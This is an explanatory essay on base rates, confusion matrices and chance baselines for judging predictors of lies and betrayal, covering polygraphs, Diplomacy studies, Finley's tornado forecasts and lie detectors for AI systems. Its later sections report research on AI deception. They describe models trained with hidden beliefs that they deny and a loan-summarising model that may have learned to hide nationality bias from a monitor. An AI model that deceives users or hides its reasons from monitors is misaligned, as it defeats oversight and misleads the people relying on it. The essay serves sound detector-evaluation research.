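# Base rates and chance baselines in judging predictions of deception and betrayal

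## Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers in several fields try to predict whether a statement is a lie or whether one ally is about to betray another, and they usually report their success as a percentage. That percentage means little unless the reader also knows how often the event happens (its base rate) and what score a person could get by guessing (the chance baseline). The same arithmetic applies to a polygraph examiner, a player in a negotiation game and a program that checks an AI system's output for lies.

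In an invented example, a lie detector judges 1,000 statements, 50 of which are lies. The detector, which could be a person, a machine or a piece of software, correctly identifies 80% of the lies and 80% of the honest statements. It therefore catches 40 lies and misses 10. Of the 950 honest statements, it clears 760 and raises false alarms on the other 190.

| | Lie | Honest statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
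| Alarm | 40 hits | 190 false alarms | 230 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 760 correct passes | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call a table of these four counts a confusion matrix. They call hits "true positives", false alarms "false positives", misses "false negatives" and correct passes "true negatives".

A case is one thing the detector judges, here a single statement. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event occurs, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. It depends on what counts as a case. If 100 people made ten statements each, and 50 of those people told one lie each, then 5% of the statements are lies and 50% of the speakers are liars.

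### Four rates from one table

Google's guide for software developers defines the four rates that people most often quote, and all of them come straight out of the table:

- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector got right: (40 + 760) / 1,000 = 80%.
- Recall is the share of lies that raised an alarm: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that raised an alarm: 190 / 950 = 20%.
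- Precision is the share of alarms that were right: 40 / 230, or about 17%.

More than four in five of the detector's alarms are wrong, which surprises people who take "80% accurate" to mean that four in five are right. A detector working as described flags four fifths of the lies and a fifth of the honest statements. Because there are 19 honest statements for every lie, its false alarms outnumber its hits.

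Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of lies to truths. Precision is calculated from a row, which includes both lies and truths, so it does depend on that ratio. If 500 of the 1,000 statements had been lies, the same detector would have produced 400 hits and 100 false alarms, and its precision would have been 80%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula for converting precision from one base rate to another. A precision figure is therefore close to uninterpretable without a base rate. Recall and the false positive rate can, at least in principle, carry over to a new setting if the new lies and truths are about as hard to tell apart as the old ones.

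The detector can be useful even with a precision of 17%. Someone with time to check 230 statements would find 40 lies by checking those that raised alarms, but only 11 or 12 on average by picking statements at random. The absence of an alarm also makes a lie less likely. Of the 770 statements that raised no alarm, 10 were lies, or about 1.3%, compared with 5% of all statements. Whether these benefits justify wrongly flagging 190 true statements depends on what happens to the people who made them.

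Accuracy fares worst in the comparison. A rule that always answers "honest" would be right about all 950 honest statements and wrong about all 50 lies. It would score 95%, fifteen points more than the detector, while detecting none of the lies. Google makes the same point with an event that occurs in 1% of cases, where always predicting that it won't happen is 99% accurate. Other guessing strategies set other baselines, but this one is enough to show that 80% can be a poor score.

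Recall is unreliable when there are few events. If a set contains 50 lies, each one changes recall by two percentage points, which is tolerable. But if it contains only two, recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the result is mostly luck.

### Moving the threshold

So far the detector has given a yes or no. Many detectors instead give a score, higher for statements that look more like lies, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a statement counts as an alarm. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

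Raising the threshold removes some false alarms but also turns some hits into misses. Lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a detector whose scores separate lies from truths more cleanly.

Here are the same 1,000 statements and the same invented detector at three settings. The middle row is the original table.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
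|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 2 | 475 | 475 | 96% | 50% | 9% | 52.3% |
| Original | 40 | 10 | 190 | 760 | 80% | 20% | 17% | 80.0% |
| High | 20 | 30 | 19 | 931 | 40% | 2% | 51% | 95.1% |

As the threshold rises down the table, precision rises and recall falls. This is usual but not guaranteed, since a higher threshold sometimes removes proportionally more hits than false alarms. Accuracy also rises, even though the detector catches fewer lies. The detector beats the rule that always answers "honest" only at the high setting, where it misses more than half the lies, and then by one statement in a thousand. When lies are this rare, a detector gains accuracy mostly by flagging few statements.

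At extreme thresholds, the detector's quality has no effect on the results. A threshold above every score produces no alarms, which is the same as the "always honest" rule. A threshold below every score flags all 1,000 statements, so recall and the false positive rate are both 100%, and precision equals the base rate of 5%.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which statistics cannot determine. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the original threshold results in 10 × 10 + 190 = 290 units of harm, compared with 495 for the low threshold and 319 for the high one. If a miss is fifty times as harmful, the low threshold results in the least harm of the three. If the two errors are equally harmful, the high threshold is best, though it makes only one fewer error than the "always honest" rule (49 compared with 50). A threshold of 0.5 is not inherently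 better than any other, and Google advises against it when one kind of error is more harmful or when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

Recall and the false positive rate have to come from the same threshold. The detector above has a recall of 96% at one setting and a false positive rate of 2% at another, so quoting the two figures together would wrongly imply that it achieves both at once.

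### What the detector is supposed to find

In the invented example, the 50 lies were given. With real data, somebody has to decide which cases go in the left-hand column, and that decision depends on how they define "lie" (or "betrayal", or "defection") and on what kind of evidence the event leaves.

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition as making a statement one believes false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it. Because this definition depends on what the speaker believes, an honest mistake is not a lie. A prisoner in a story by Jean-Paul Sartre lies by this definition even though his statement is true. He tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing the comrade is somewhere else,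 but the comrade is there. The definition also does not require that anyone be deceived.

Deception differs from lying in that it must succeed and doesn't require a false statement. To deceive someone, in the traditional sense, is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. Mary answers, truthfully, that her ex-boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived John without lying. A detector built to find false statements should not flag her answer, and whether that counts as a miss or a correct pass depends on whether the researcher meant to detect deception or lying.

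Some borderline cases of lying are also disputed. Under the traditional definition, a guilty witness who denies everything despite overwhelming evidence, expecting nobody to believe him, is not lying because he does not intend to deceive. Several philosophers think he plainly is lying and have rewritten the definition to include him. The choice of definition hardly matters for most data sets, but it could change the base rate considerably in a collection of courtroom denials.

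Since nobody can observe what a speaker believed, the most direct evidence of a lie is usually the speaker's own admission. Researchers may therefore ask people to mark each of their messages as truthful or not. Another method is to compare what people promised with what they then did, but the two methods can disagree. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players, as the powers of Europe around 1914, negotiate and then submit their moves simultaneously. Germany asked France to keep the territory of Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked the message as truthful, and moved into Burgundy. France may have meant it and then changed its mind, in which case it broke a promise but did not lie, or the player may have marked the message wrongly.

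Comparing words with moves also produces errors, particularly when software does it. In another exchange from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a program misread Italy's conditional agreement with Turkey as a promise to move into Serbia, then flagged a deception when Italy did not move there.

The philosophical paper *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that every betrayal is a breach of trust, but that most everyday breaches of trust are not betrayals because betrayal requires a relationship that depends on loyalty. An author who promises a journal an article and never delivers it has let the editor down, while one who writes the article and sends it to a rival journal may have betrayed the editor. A workable definition for prediction is a hostile act that breaks an established cooperative relationship. In a game like Diplomacy, the moves show both the cooperation and the hostile act.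 A player can order a unit to support another player's unit, which is hard to read as anything but friendly, and later invade that player's territory.

Counting betrayals requires a threshold for friendship. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) defines a friendship as at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support that span at least three seasons (the game's main unit of time), with no gap of more than five seasons between friendly acts. A betrayal is a friendship that ends with at least two hostile acts, and the betrayer is whoever attacked first. The paper leaves out ambiguous moves, such as two allies marching into the same empty territory, which players sometimes arrange to keep it empty. These rules are sensible choices, but they exclude an attack on a partner of one season and an ally who secretly passes plans to an enemy without ever making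 a hostile move.

Defection is the easiest of the four to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The choice itself is the defection, so recording it doesn't require guessing at beliefs or measuring a friendship. For the same reason, a defection implies less, since two strangers who have promised each other nothing can both defect without lying to or betraying each other.

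A single episode often fits some of these words and not others. Suppose a long-standing ally promises on Monday not to attack, means it, then changes his mind and attacks on Tuesday. He has defected and betrayed his partner, but he did not lie. A detector that raised no alarm over Monday's message scores a correct pass if the researcher was counting lies and a miss if she was counting betrayals.

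"Will this ally betray me?" has one answer for the whole alliance, but "When?" comes up again every season the alliance survives. The relevant figure for "When?" is the hazard, the chance of a break this season given that none has come yet. The two questions have different cases and different base rates, and a detector may be good at one and poor at the other.

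## Checking what the test cases are

An accuracy figure describes only the cases in the test, so a reader should check those cases before relying on the figure. The reader should find out which event the detector had to predict, what counted as one case, in what ratio the researchers mixed event cases with harmless ones, and where the labels came from. Most papers give all four in their methods section.

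The Diplomacy study by Niculae and colleagues, whose definitions of friendship and betrayal appear above, is good to practise on because they explain how they built the test and have published the data.

### Event, unit and mix in the Diplomacy study

Niculae and colleagues searched 249 online games, containing about 145,000 messages, and found 250 betrayals. They paired each betrayal with the most similar friendship that never broke, meaning one of about the same length at about the same point in the game. *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) contains the resulting 500 alliances, half of which end in betrayal.

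The researchers reduced the messages to features, such as how positive and polite each player sounded, how often each used planning words like "next", and how much each wrote. A logistic regression, which weights features to estimate a probability, then predicted whether the alliance would break. It used only messages from before the last friendly act, while the two players still looked like allies.

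Niculae and colleagues tested predictions of whether an alliance would end in betrayal at some point. They gave every season the label of its alliance, so a season long before the attack counted as a betrayal season even if the eventual betrayer had not yet thought of attacking. They separately tested predictions of when the betrayal would happen, on a different set of cases.

Each case was one season, with 663 from broken alliances and 712 from lasting ones, for a total of 1,375. The model predicted 57% of them correctly. Always predicting the more common outcome, known as the majority baseline, would have been right 712 times, or 52%. So the model got about 72 more seasons right than a rule that ignores the messages. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between prediction and truth, was 0.14, where uninformed guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

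That is a small edge, and 1,375 seasons are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because seasons from one alliance share the same two players, writing habits and label. If all the seasons were independent, the standard error of the accuracy (how much it typically varies by chance) would be about 1.3 percentage points, and the five-point lead would be nearly four times that. If only the 500 alliances are independent, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the lead is a little over twice that, which is still probably not luck but is much weaker evidence. Niculae and colleagues never trained and tested the model on seasons from the same game, so its accuracy could not come from alliances that were also in the training data. They also report that the result beats chance with 95% confidence, using a bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times to see how much the result changes.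 They do not say whether they redrew single seasons or whole alliances.

The mix resulted from the matching, which was done for a good reason. In the full set of games, 35% of friendships that had lasted two seasons ended, compared with 23% of those in which the players had helped each other for ten seasons or more. A program given unmatched alliances could therefore beat guessing by counting seasons, without learning anything from what the players wrote. After matching, Niculae and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in length or in game time, so those two variables cannot explain why the model did better than guessing, but others might. For example, a player who is winning may write more cheerfully and also have more to gain from an attack, and matching on time does not control for that.

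Half of these alliances end in betrayal because Niculae and colleagues matched each broken friendship with a lasting one. The data set therefore can't show the natural base rate of betrayal in Diplomacy alliances, or how often an alarm would be right in an ordinary game. The matched friendships are also untypical of lasting friendships in general, since the researchers picked them for their resemblance to broken ones. A betrayal needed at least two attacks and a lasting friendship had to have none, so the data set leaves out friendships followed by exactly one attack, which real players also have to judge.

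In another Diplomacy data set, the base rate varies with what is counted, even within the same games, so someone who read only "lies in Diplomacy messages" could assume any of several rates. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses messages from twelve games in which the players marked their own lies. The evaluation sample of 1,000 messages contained 80 lies, or 8%. "Deceptive moves", the category closest to what the researchers wanted to detect, make up less than 1.7% of all messages. The training data included 344 messages for which experts had written out the negotiations by hand, and 59 of those, or 17%, were lies.

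Tests of lie detectors for AI systems need true and false answers with matching system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three language models. For the false answers, the system prompt cast the model as, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For the true answers, it told the model to be a helpful assistant. A detector could get every one of these cases right from the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore built a second version in which the true and the false answer both appear under the flat-earther's prompt, so a detector can't use the prompt to tell them apart.

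Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Many failed, particularly in the version with the shared prompt. They also built three test sets in which truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it. In one, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction ("Give your answer in square brackets") and the wrong answer obeys it. Each probe failed on at least one of the three sets, so some of what the probes had learned from their original training data was something other than truth.

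### Whether the model beat the players

Niculae and colleagues' claim that their model was "outperforming the players" is much weaker than it looks. They draw this conclusion in the slides for a talk on the study, which list the human players at 52% accuracy and an MCC of 0, and the model at 57% and 0.14.

Niculae and colleagues inferred the players' predictions from their moves instead of asking for them, reasoning that someone who expected an attack would not have helped the attacker. The data set included only alliances with mutual support, so every victim had given such help, as had the players in the lasting friendships. On this reading, every player predicted loyalty every time, which matches the majority baseline and was right about the 712 lasting seasons and wrong about the other 663. Niculae and colleagues concede that the players are at chance "by virtue of how the dataset is constructed",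 which means they would have been at chance however shrewd they were.

Players who foresee a betrayal can be missing from the data or misclassified in it. If a player stops supporting her partner early enough, the pair may never meet the definition of a friendship, in which case the data will not include their alliance. If she moves her armies back to guard her border and her partner gives up the plan, no betrayal takes place, and the data don't show that she suspected him correctly. If she attacks first, the coding rule records her as the betrayer and the partner who was plotting against her as the unsuspecting victim. Studying only the betrayals that surprised someone leaves out these successful detections, so it can't show how well players detect betrayal.

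Support is also poor evidence of trust, since a player may suspect her ally and keep helping him because she has no better ally. The model also learned from hundreds of alliances whose endings the researchers already knew, an advantage no player had.

None of this affects the study's main question, whether friendly conversation contains signs of a coming betrayal. It made sense to answer that question using only alliances in which the victim still behaved as a friend. The result supports the modest claim that the messages contain a faint signal which the victims did not act on. To test whether the model outperforms people, a study would need to ask players each season how likely a betrayal was, then score their forecasts and the model's on the same seasons.

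*More Victories, Less Cooperation* comes closer to a real measurement, though of how well players spot individual lies. Players marked incoming messages that they suspected were lies. Of 2,276 messages that humans received from other humans, they marked 162 and were right about five. The senders admitted that 45 of the messages were lies, so marking 162 at random would have caught about three. These players were bad at spotting individual lies, and this time the finding doesn't follow from how the researchers chose the cases. It is only weak evidence about whether the players could have judged an alliance as a whole.

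### From single turns to whole runs

Researchers often score a detector on smaller units than its users care about. A Diplomacy player wants to know about the alliance and cares only indirectly about a single season. An operator monitoring an AI agent may have a detector that scores each turn (one message or one action), but usually has to decide whether to investigate the whole run.

Suppose the detector has a false positive rate of 1% per turn, and the operator investigates any run with at least one alarm. If the turns are independent, the chance that an honest run of 20 turns raises no alarm is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The operator would therefore investigate about 18% of honest 20-turn runs, and about 63% of honest 100-turn runs.

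Turns from the same run are often not independent. Something about a run, such as an unusual topic or a blunt writing style, may set the detector off repeatedly. With a false positive rate of 1% per turn, the detector raises about 200 false alarms in 1,000 honest runs of 20 turns each, whether or not the turns are independent. If they are independent, the alarms fall on about 182 different runs, so the false positive rate per run is about 18%. If each run has either 20 alarms or none, they fall on 10 runs, and the rate per run is 1%. Most real detectors will fall somewhere in between, and the rate per turn isn't enough to determine where. An operator can measure the rate per run by taking complete honest runs, applying the exact rule they will use, and counting how many runs raise an alarm.

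Recall changes as well. If a run contains five deceptive turns and the detector catches 30% of such turns independently, it catches at least one of them in 83% of runs. If the run contains a single deceptive turn, the detector still catches it 30% of the time, but measured recall rises to about 42%, because a run also counts as a hit when the detector misses the deceptive turn and wrongly flags one of the 19 honest turns.

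### What wrong labels do to a score

The labels in the Diplomacy study are mostly reliable because they come from recorded moves, although some friendships may count as lasting only because the game ended before a betrayal happened. Labels for lies are less reliable, and when lies are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort a score.

If a set of 10,000 cases contains 100 real deceptions, and the person labelling them finds all 100 but also mislabels 1% of the 9,900 honest cases as deceptive, the set will list 199 deceptions, 99 of them wrong. A perfect detector flags only the 100 real ones, so its measured recall is 100 out of 199, or about 50%. Its precision and false positive rate still look perfect, so a reader would naturally conclude that it flags only clear cases and misses half of all deceptions.

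The opposite mistake barely matters here. If the labeller marks 1% of the real deceptions as honest, only one label is wrong, and the perfect detector appears to have raised one false alarm. Mistakes in the common class matter much more because they can easily outnumber all the cases in the rare one. Balanced samples lose the base rate, but they do protect against this problem. In a set of 5,000 deceptions and 5,000 honest cases, marking 1% of the honest cases as deceptions adds only 50 wrong labels, and the perfect detector's apparent recall is 99%.

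Worse, wrong labels can raise a detector's score if it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. A detector that flags all 199 listed cases gets a perfect score, beating the detector that was right. A detector trained on the faulty labels is likely to learn some of the labeller's mistakes.

### Labelling deception in AI systems

When the speaker is a person, a researcher can at least ask them, but with AI systems the right label is often unclear even when everybody can read the full transcript. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to evaluate such a detector. Their concern is strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To apply that label, a researcher has to know something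 about what the model believes and what it is trying to do, and the same transcript often fits more than one account of these.

Apparent deception may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues think that a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. A model trained to summarise loan applications is harder to classify. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have worked out how to hide its reasons or simply picked up a habit. To tell which, researchers would have to vary what the other party believes and see whether the model's behaviour changes.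 Few data sets include such tests for each case.

Role-play is another possible explanation for a model's false statement. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a scenario where the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach that the agent wants to hide. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark's rule counts this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, and compare it to an actor saying false lines on stage.

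A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer, they found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. By contrast, when a model was playing one of the MASK characters, telling it that it could stop role-playing nearly always got it to drop the character. The usual way to label a lie is to ask a question in a neutral setting, ask again under pressure, and call the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. This method assumes that the model believes the same thing in both settings.

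Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these difficulties:

- Researchers can look for known falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, and ignore its intentions. This removes the need to prove a motive, but they still have to establish the belief.
- They can take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model that writes down a plan to deceive is easy to label. One that deceives without writing it down gets the label "honest", so a test built this way can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of talk about deception.
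- They can train a false belief into a model, so that they know what it believes. But checking that the training worked raises the same question about belief as before.
- They can study deception as it occurs in realistic tasks, where a model's actions may contradict its words. Such cases tend to have more possible explanations than laboratory ones.
- They can hope that a detector built on simple cases will also work on strategic ones. It might, but nobody can confirm this without some strategic cases to test it on.

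They regard all five as useful and none as sufficient. Of the five, known falsehoods look the most promising to me as a target for near-term tests,

 because for a plain factual statement a researcher can put the question in many wordings and settings and see whether the answers agree.

A definition of lying must also specify whose belief counts, the model's or that of the character it plays. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, which they check by asking each question five times. Under this rule, a model that says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther is lying. They chose the rule for safety reasons, because the user receives the same falsehood whatever produced it.

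A model trained to say something false is not necessarily lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A detector that does not flag such a model's statements as lies may therefore be correct, even if the test counts this as a failure.

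Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own whose hidden beliefs show up in their written reasoning. One believes that the user is female. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. These labels are much better, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they are circular. Proving that a model holds the contrary belief already detects the lie, so the test can contain only lies that somebody has a way of detecting. The method also favors a detector that reads the chain of thought. That detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of recall and the share of honest cases passed, where 0.5 is chance), while the other detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues attribute part of that lead to their having used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs.

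*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic study of August 2026, gives some idea of how unstable such labels are. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues first labelled answers by signals such as whether a model changed its answer under pressure. They then had another model, GPT-5, judge these answers using the full facts of each case. About 25% of the labels changed. For self-sycophancy, in which a model favours its own earlier output despite contrary evidence, 46% changed, compared with the 50% disagreement expected between two sets of labels assigned by tossing a coin.

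Random variation caused part of the problem. When a user hints at an answer, a model sometimes switches towards the hint or away from it by chance. The first method counted every switch towards the hint as sycophancy, so it misclassified some random switches as lies.

Wherever the two sets of labels disagree, one label is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 25%. The 25% can't be read as the error rate of the original labels alone, since GPT-5 may have changed some that were right. Hopkins and colleagues checked GPT-5's labels against those of one human annotator on about ten examples of each type. GPT-5 agreed with her on all ten sycophancy cases, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the game cases. With ten examples, 80% agreement is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels, and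 they list reflexive answers and changed beliefs among the possible reasons why their detectors did poorly on unfamiliar types of lie.

### Labels that depend on the test

Polygraph researchers have argued for decades about a different fault, in which the detector's verdict affects which cases enter the study. In the most common forensic test, the examiner compares a suspect's bodily reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to vaguer questions about past misdeeds. A stronger reaction to the crime questions counts as a sign of deception. To measure how often the verdicts are right in real investigations, researchers need to know who was guilty, and for that they usually rely on confessions.

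*Forensic "Lie Detection"* (Iacono, 2001) explains the problem with using confessions to check polygraph results. Police tend to use the polygraph when they have little other evidence. They test suspects until one fails, then interrogate that person in the hope of a confession. Nobody presses a guilty suspect who passes, so he does not confess, and an innocent suspect who fails has nothing to confess. Studies that include only cases confirmed by confession therefore leave out both kinds of mistake.

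An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Police have 80 cases, each with two suspects, one of them guilty. They use a polygraph that is no better than a coin toss, testing the suspects in random order and stopping when one fails. On average, they will carry out 120 tests and get 60 wrong. Thirty guilty suspects will fail. If half of them confess, there will be 15 cases with confessions. In five of those, the police will already have tested the innocent suspect, who must have passed, because a fail would have ended the testing. A researcher who collects only the cases with confessions will therefore find 20 test results, 15 for guilty suspects and five for innocent ones, all of them correct.

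Researchers usually have a second examiner rescore the charts without knowing the facts of the case. This doesn't help much, because examiners score charts so consistently that the second score is usually close to the first. Iacono cites a study of 267 charts in which the reliability between the original and second scorings was 0.93.

Iacono knew of only one study that avoided the problem, which he and Christopher Patrick carried out with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police in 1991. They took cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph and looked for confessions that came later, from further police work. The test had correctly classified 57% of the innocent suspects. They couldn't give a figure for guilty suspects, because police generally stopped investigating once somebody failed. This may also have inflated the 57%, since police were likely to stop investigating when an innocent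 suspect failed badly, leaving his innocence unconfirmed.

Some evidence, though, suggests that confessors are not unusually easy to detect. Krapohl, Shull and Ryan (2002), in *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, drew on 3,349 examinations from the US Army's criminal investigators. They compared guilty suspects who had confessed with guilty suspects whom investigators had caught by other means, and found no significant difference in how detectable they were. But the comparison covers only guilty people whose guilt was eventually confirmed, so it leaves out those who passed and were never caught, as well as innocent people who failed.

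*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), which reviews the research since a critical 2003 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, concludes that the test does better than chance but that its error rate remains unknown. Honts, Thurber and Handler reject the critics' arguments in *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (2021). They pooled 138 data sets and found a correlation of 0.69 between guilt and the test's outcome, counting inconclusive results. Many of those data sets come from laboratory experiments, which have no labelling problem because the experimenter decides who commits the mock crime. Critics reply that volunteers have little to lose, but Honts and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the volunteers' motivation, which is some reason to think that the laboratory results apply to real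 cases. They accept that the field research has limitations. Where field studies all rely on confessions, pooling more of them makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias.

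## Choosing the chance baseline

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes. Twice a day he declared conditions favourable or unfavourable for them in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the results for March, April and May:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
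|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6%. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. In *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, Beh (2024) quotes an August 1884 letter to *Science*, signed "G", whose writer complained that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and average at least 95%.

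Finley's forecasts differed from those of a forecaster who always said "no tornado" only when Finley predicted one. Each correct alarm put him one forecast ahead and each false alarm put him one behind, so he could win on accuracy only if more than half of his alarms were right. With 28 correct alarms and 72 false ones, he finished 44 behind. Likewise, any detector of a rare event is more accurate than always answering "no" only if more than half of its alarms are right.

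The geologist G. K. Gilbert made the same complaint in a meteorological journal that September. In a passage transcribed by Halbert (2021, *Library Series*), Gilbert says that always predicting no tornado would have beaten Finley in every period Finley published. By the monthly counts in Murphy's article, Gilbert was right about the total and three of the four sets, but wrong about the eight-hour forecasts for May. Finley raised ten alarms in that set, eight of them correct, and got 550 of 558 forecasts right. Always predicting no tornado would have got 544 right.

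### Gilbert's and Peirce's scores

Finley's forecasts had some value. He predicted 28 of 51 tornadoes, while someone who always forecast no tornado would have predicted none. His critics wanted a score that credited him for those 28 without rewarding him for the 2,680 times he correctly forecast no tornado.

Gilbert excluded the cases in which a tornado was neither forecast nor observed. He divided the hits by the remaining cases, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. If the 100 alarms had been placed at random among the 2,803 forecasts, they would have hit about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 tornadoes by chance. Gilbert subtracted these chance hits from both the numerator and the denominator, which gives (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216. A random forecaster scores 0 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

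The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce published a different answer that November. He imagined that two witnesses had produced the forecasts between them. An infallible witness answers a share *i* of the questions, and an ignorant one answers the rest, saying "tornado" at some fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. Peirce proposed *i* as the measure of success. To find it, one writes down what the pair would produce:

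- Recall is *i* + (1 − *i*)*j*, because the infallible witness catches every tornado he is asked about and the ignorant one catches a share *j* of the others.
- The false positive rate is (1 − *i*)*j*, because only the ignorant witness raises false alarms.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *i*, so Peirce's score is recall minus the false positive rate. For Finley, it is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Finley's record is what we would expect if an infallible witness had answered about 52% of the questions and an ignorant one had answered the rest, saying "tornado" about 5.5% of the time.

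Both scores put random forecasting at 0, yet one gives Finley 0.22 and the other, Peirce's, gives him 0.52. They differ mainly in how heavily they penalise false alarms. In Peirce's score a hit adds 1/51 and a false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so Finley's 72 false alarms put his score less than 0.03 below his recall. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's score moves towards plain recall when events are rare. A forecaster would maximise that score by announcing a tornado whenever the chance of one exceeded the base rate, here 1.8%, but would maximise accuracy by announcing one only when the chance exceeded 50%. It isn't obvious that either threshold would suit a farmer in Kansas.

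The mathematician M. H. Doolittle added a third score, which is 0.142 for Finley. Murphy points out that this score is the square of the correlation between forecast and outcome, so Finley's MCC is its square root, 0.377. Several people have rediscovered Peirce's score too, and medical researchers know it as Youden's J, after a 1950 paper.

Some writers in the 1880s and 1890s did not want to judge forecasts by a single number. Doolittle also worked out a version of accuracy that removed the successes expected by chance, but he rejected it. He thought Finley's percentage mixed two unlike kinds of prediction, and that correcting the mixture for chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". Wladimir Köppen preferred to list what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, and these two figures are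 easier to understand than any of the scores.

### Four guessers

Besides the ignoramus, papers on lie detection compare their results with a coin toss, or with a guesser who says "lie" about as often as lies occur. The choice of baseline can make a detector look good or bad.

All these guessers work the same way. They answer "yes" (the event is present) to some share *q* of the cases without looking at them, and they differ only in *q*. If the base rate is *p*, the four cells of the table have these expected shares:

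- hits: *pq*
- misses: *p*(1 − *q*)
- false alarms: (1 − *p*)*q*
- correct passes: (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Recall and the false positive rate both equal *q*, because the guesser flags events and harmless cases at the same rate. Precision equals *p*, as long as the guesser flags at least one case. The usual scores follow from these three values.

Accuracy is hits plus correct passes, *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

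Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed. For a guesser, these are *q* and 1 − *q*, so balanced accuracy is (*q* + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 0.5 whatever the value of *q*. Peirce's score is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so it is 0 for every guesser.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which for a guesser is 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). With real counts, an equivalent and easier calculation is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of alarms and events.

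The numerator of MCC is hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses, and the denominator is the square root of the product of the table's four row and column totals. For a guesser, the two products in the numerator are equal, so the score is 0.

Putting in the four values of *q* gives:

| Guesser | *q* | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 1 − *p* | 0.5 | 0 | 0 by convention |
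| Always yes | 1 | *p* | 0.5 | 2*p* / (1 + *p*) | 0 by convention |
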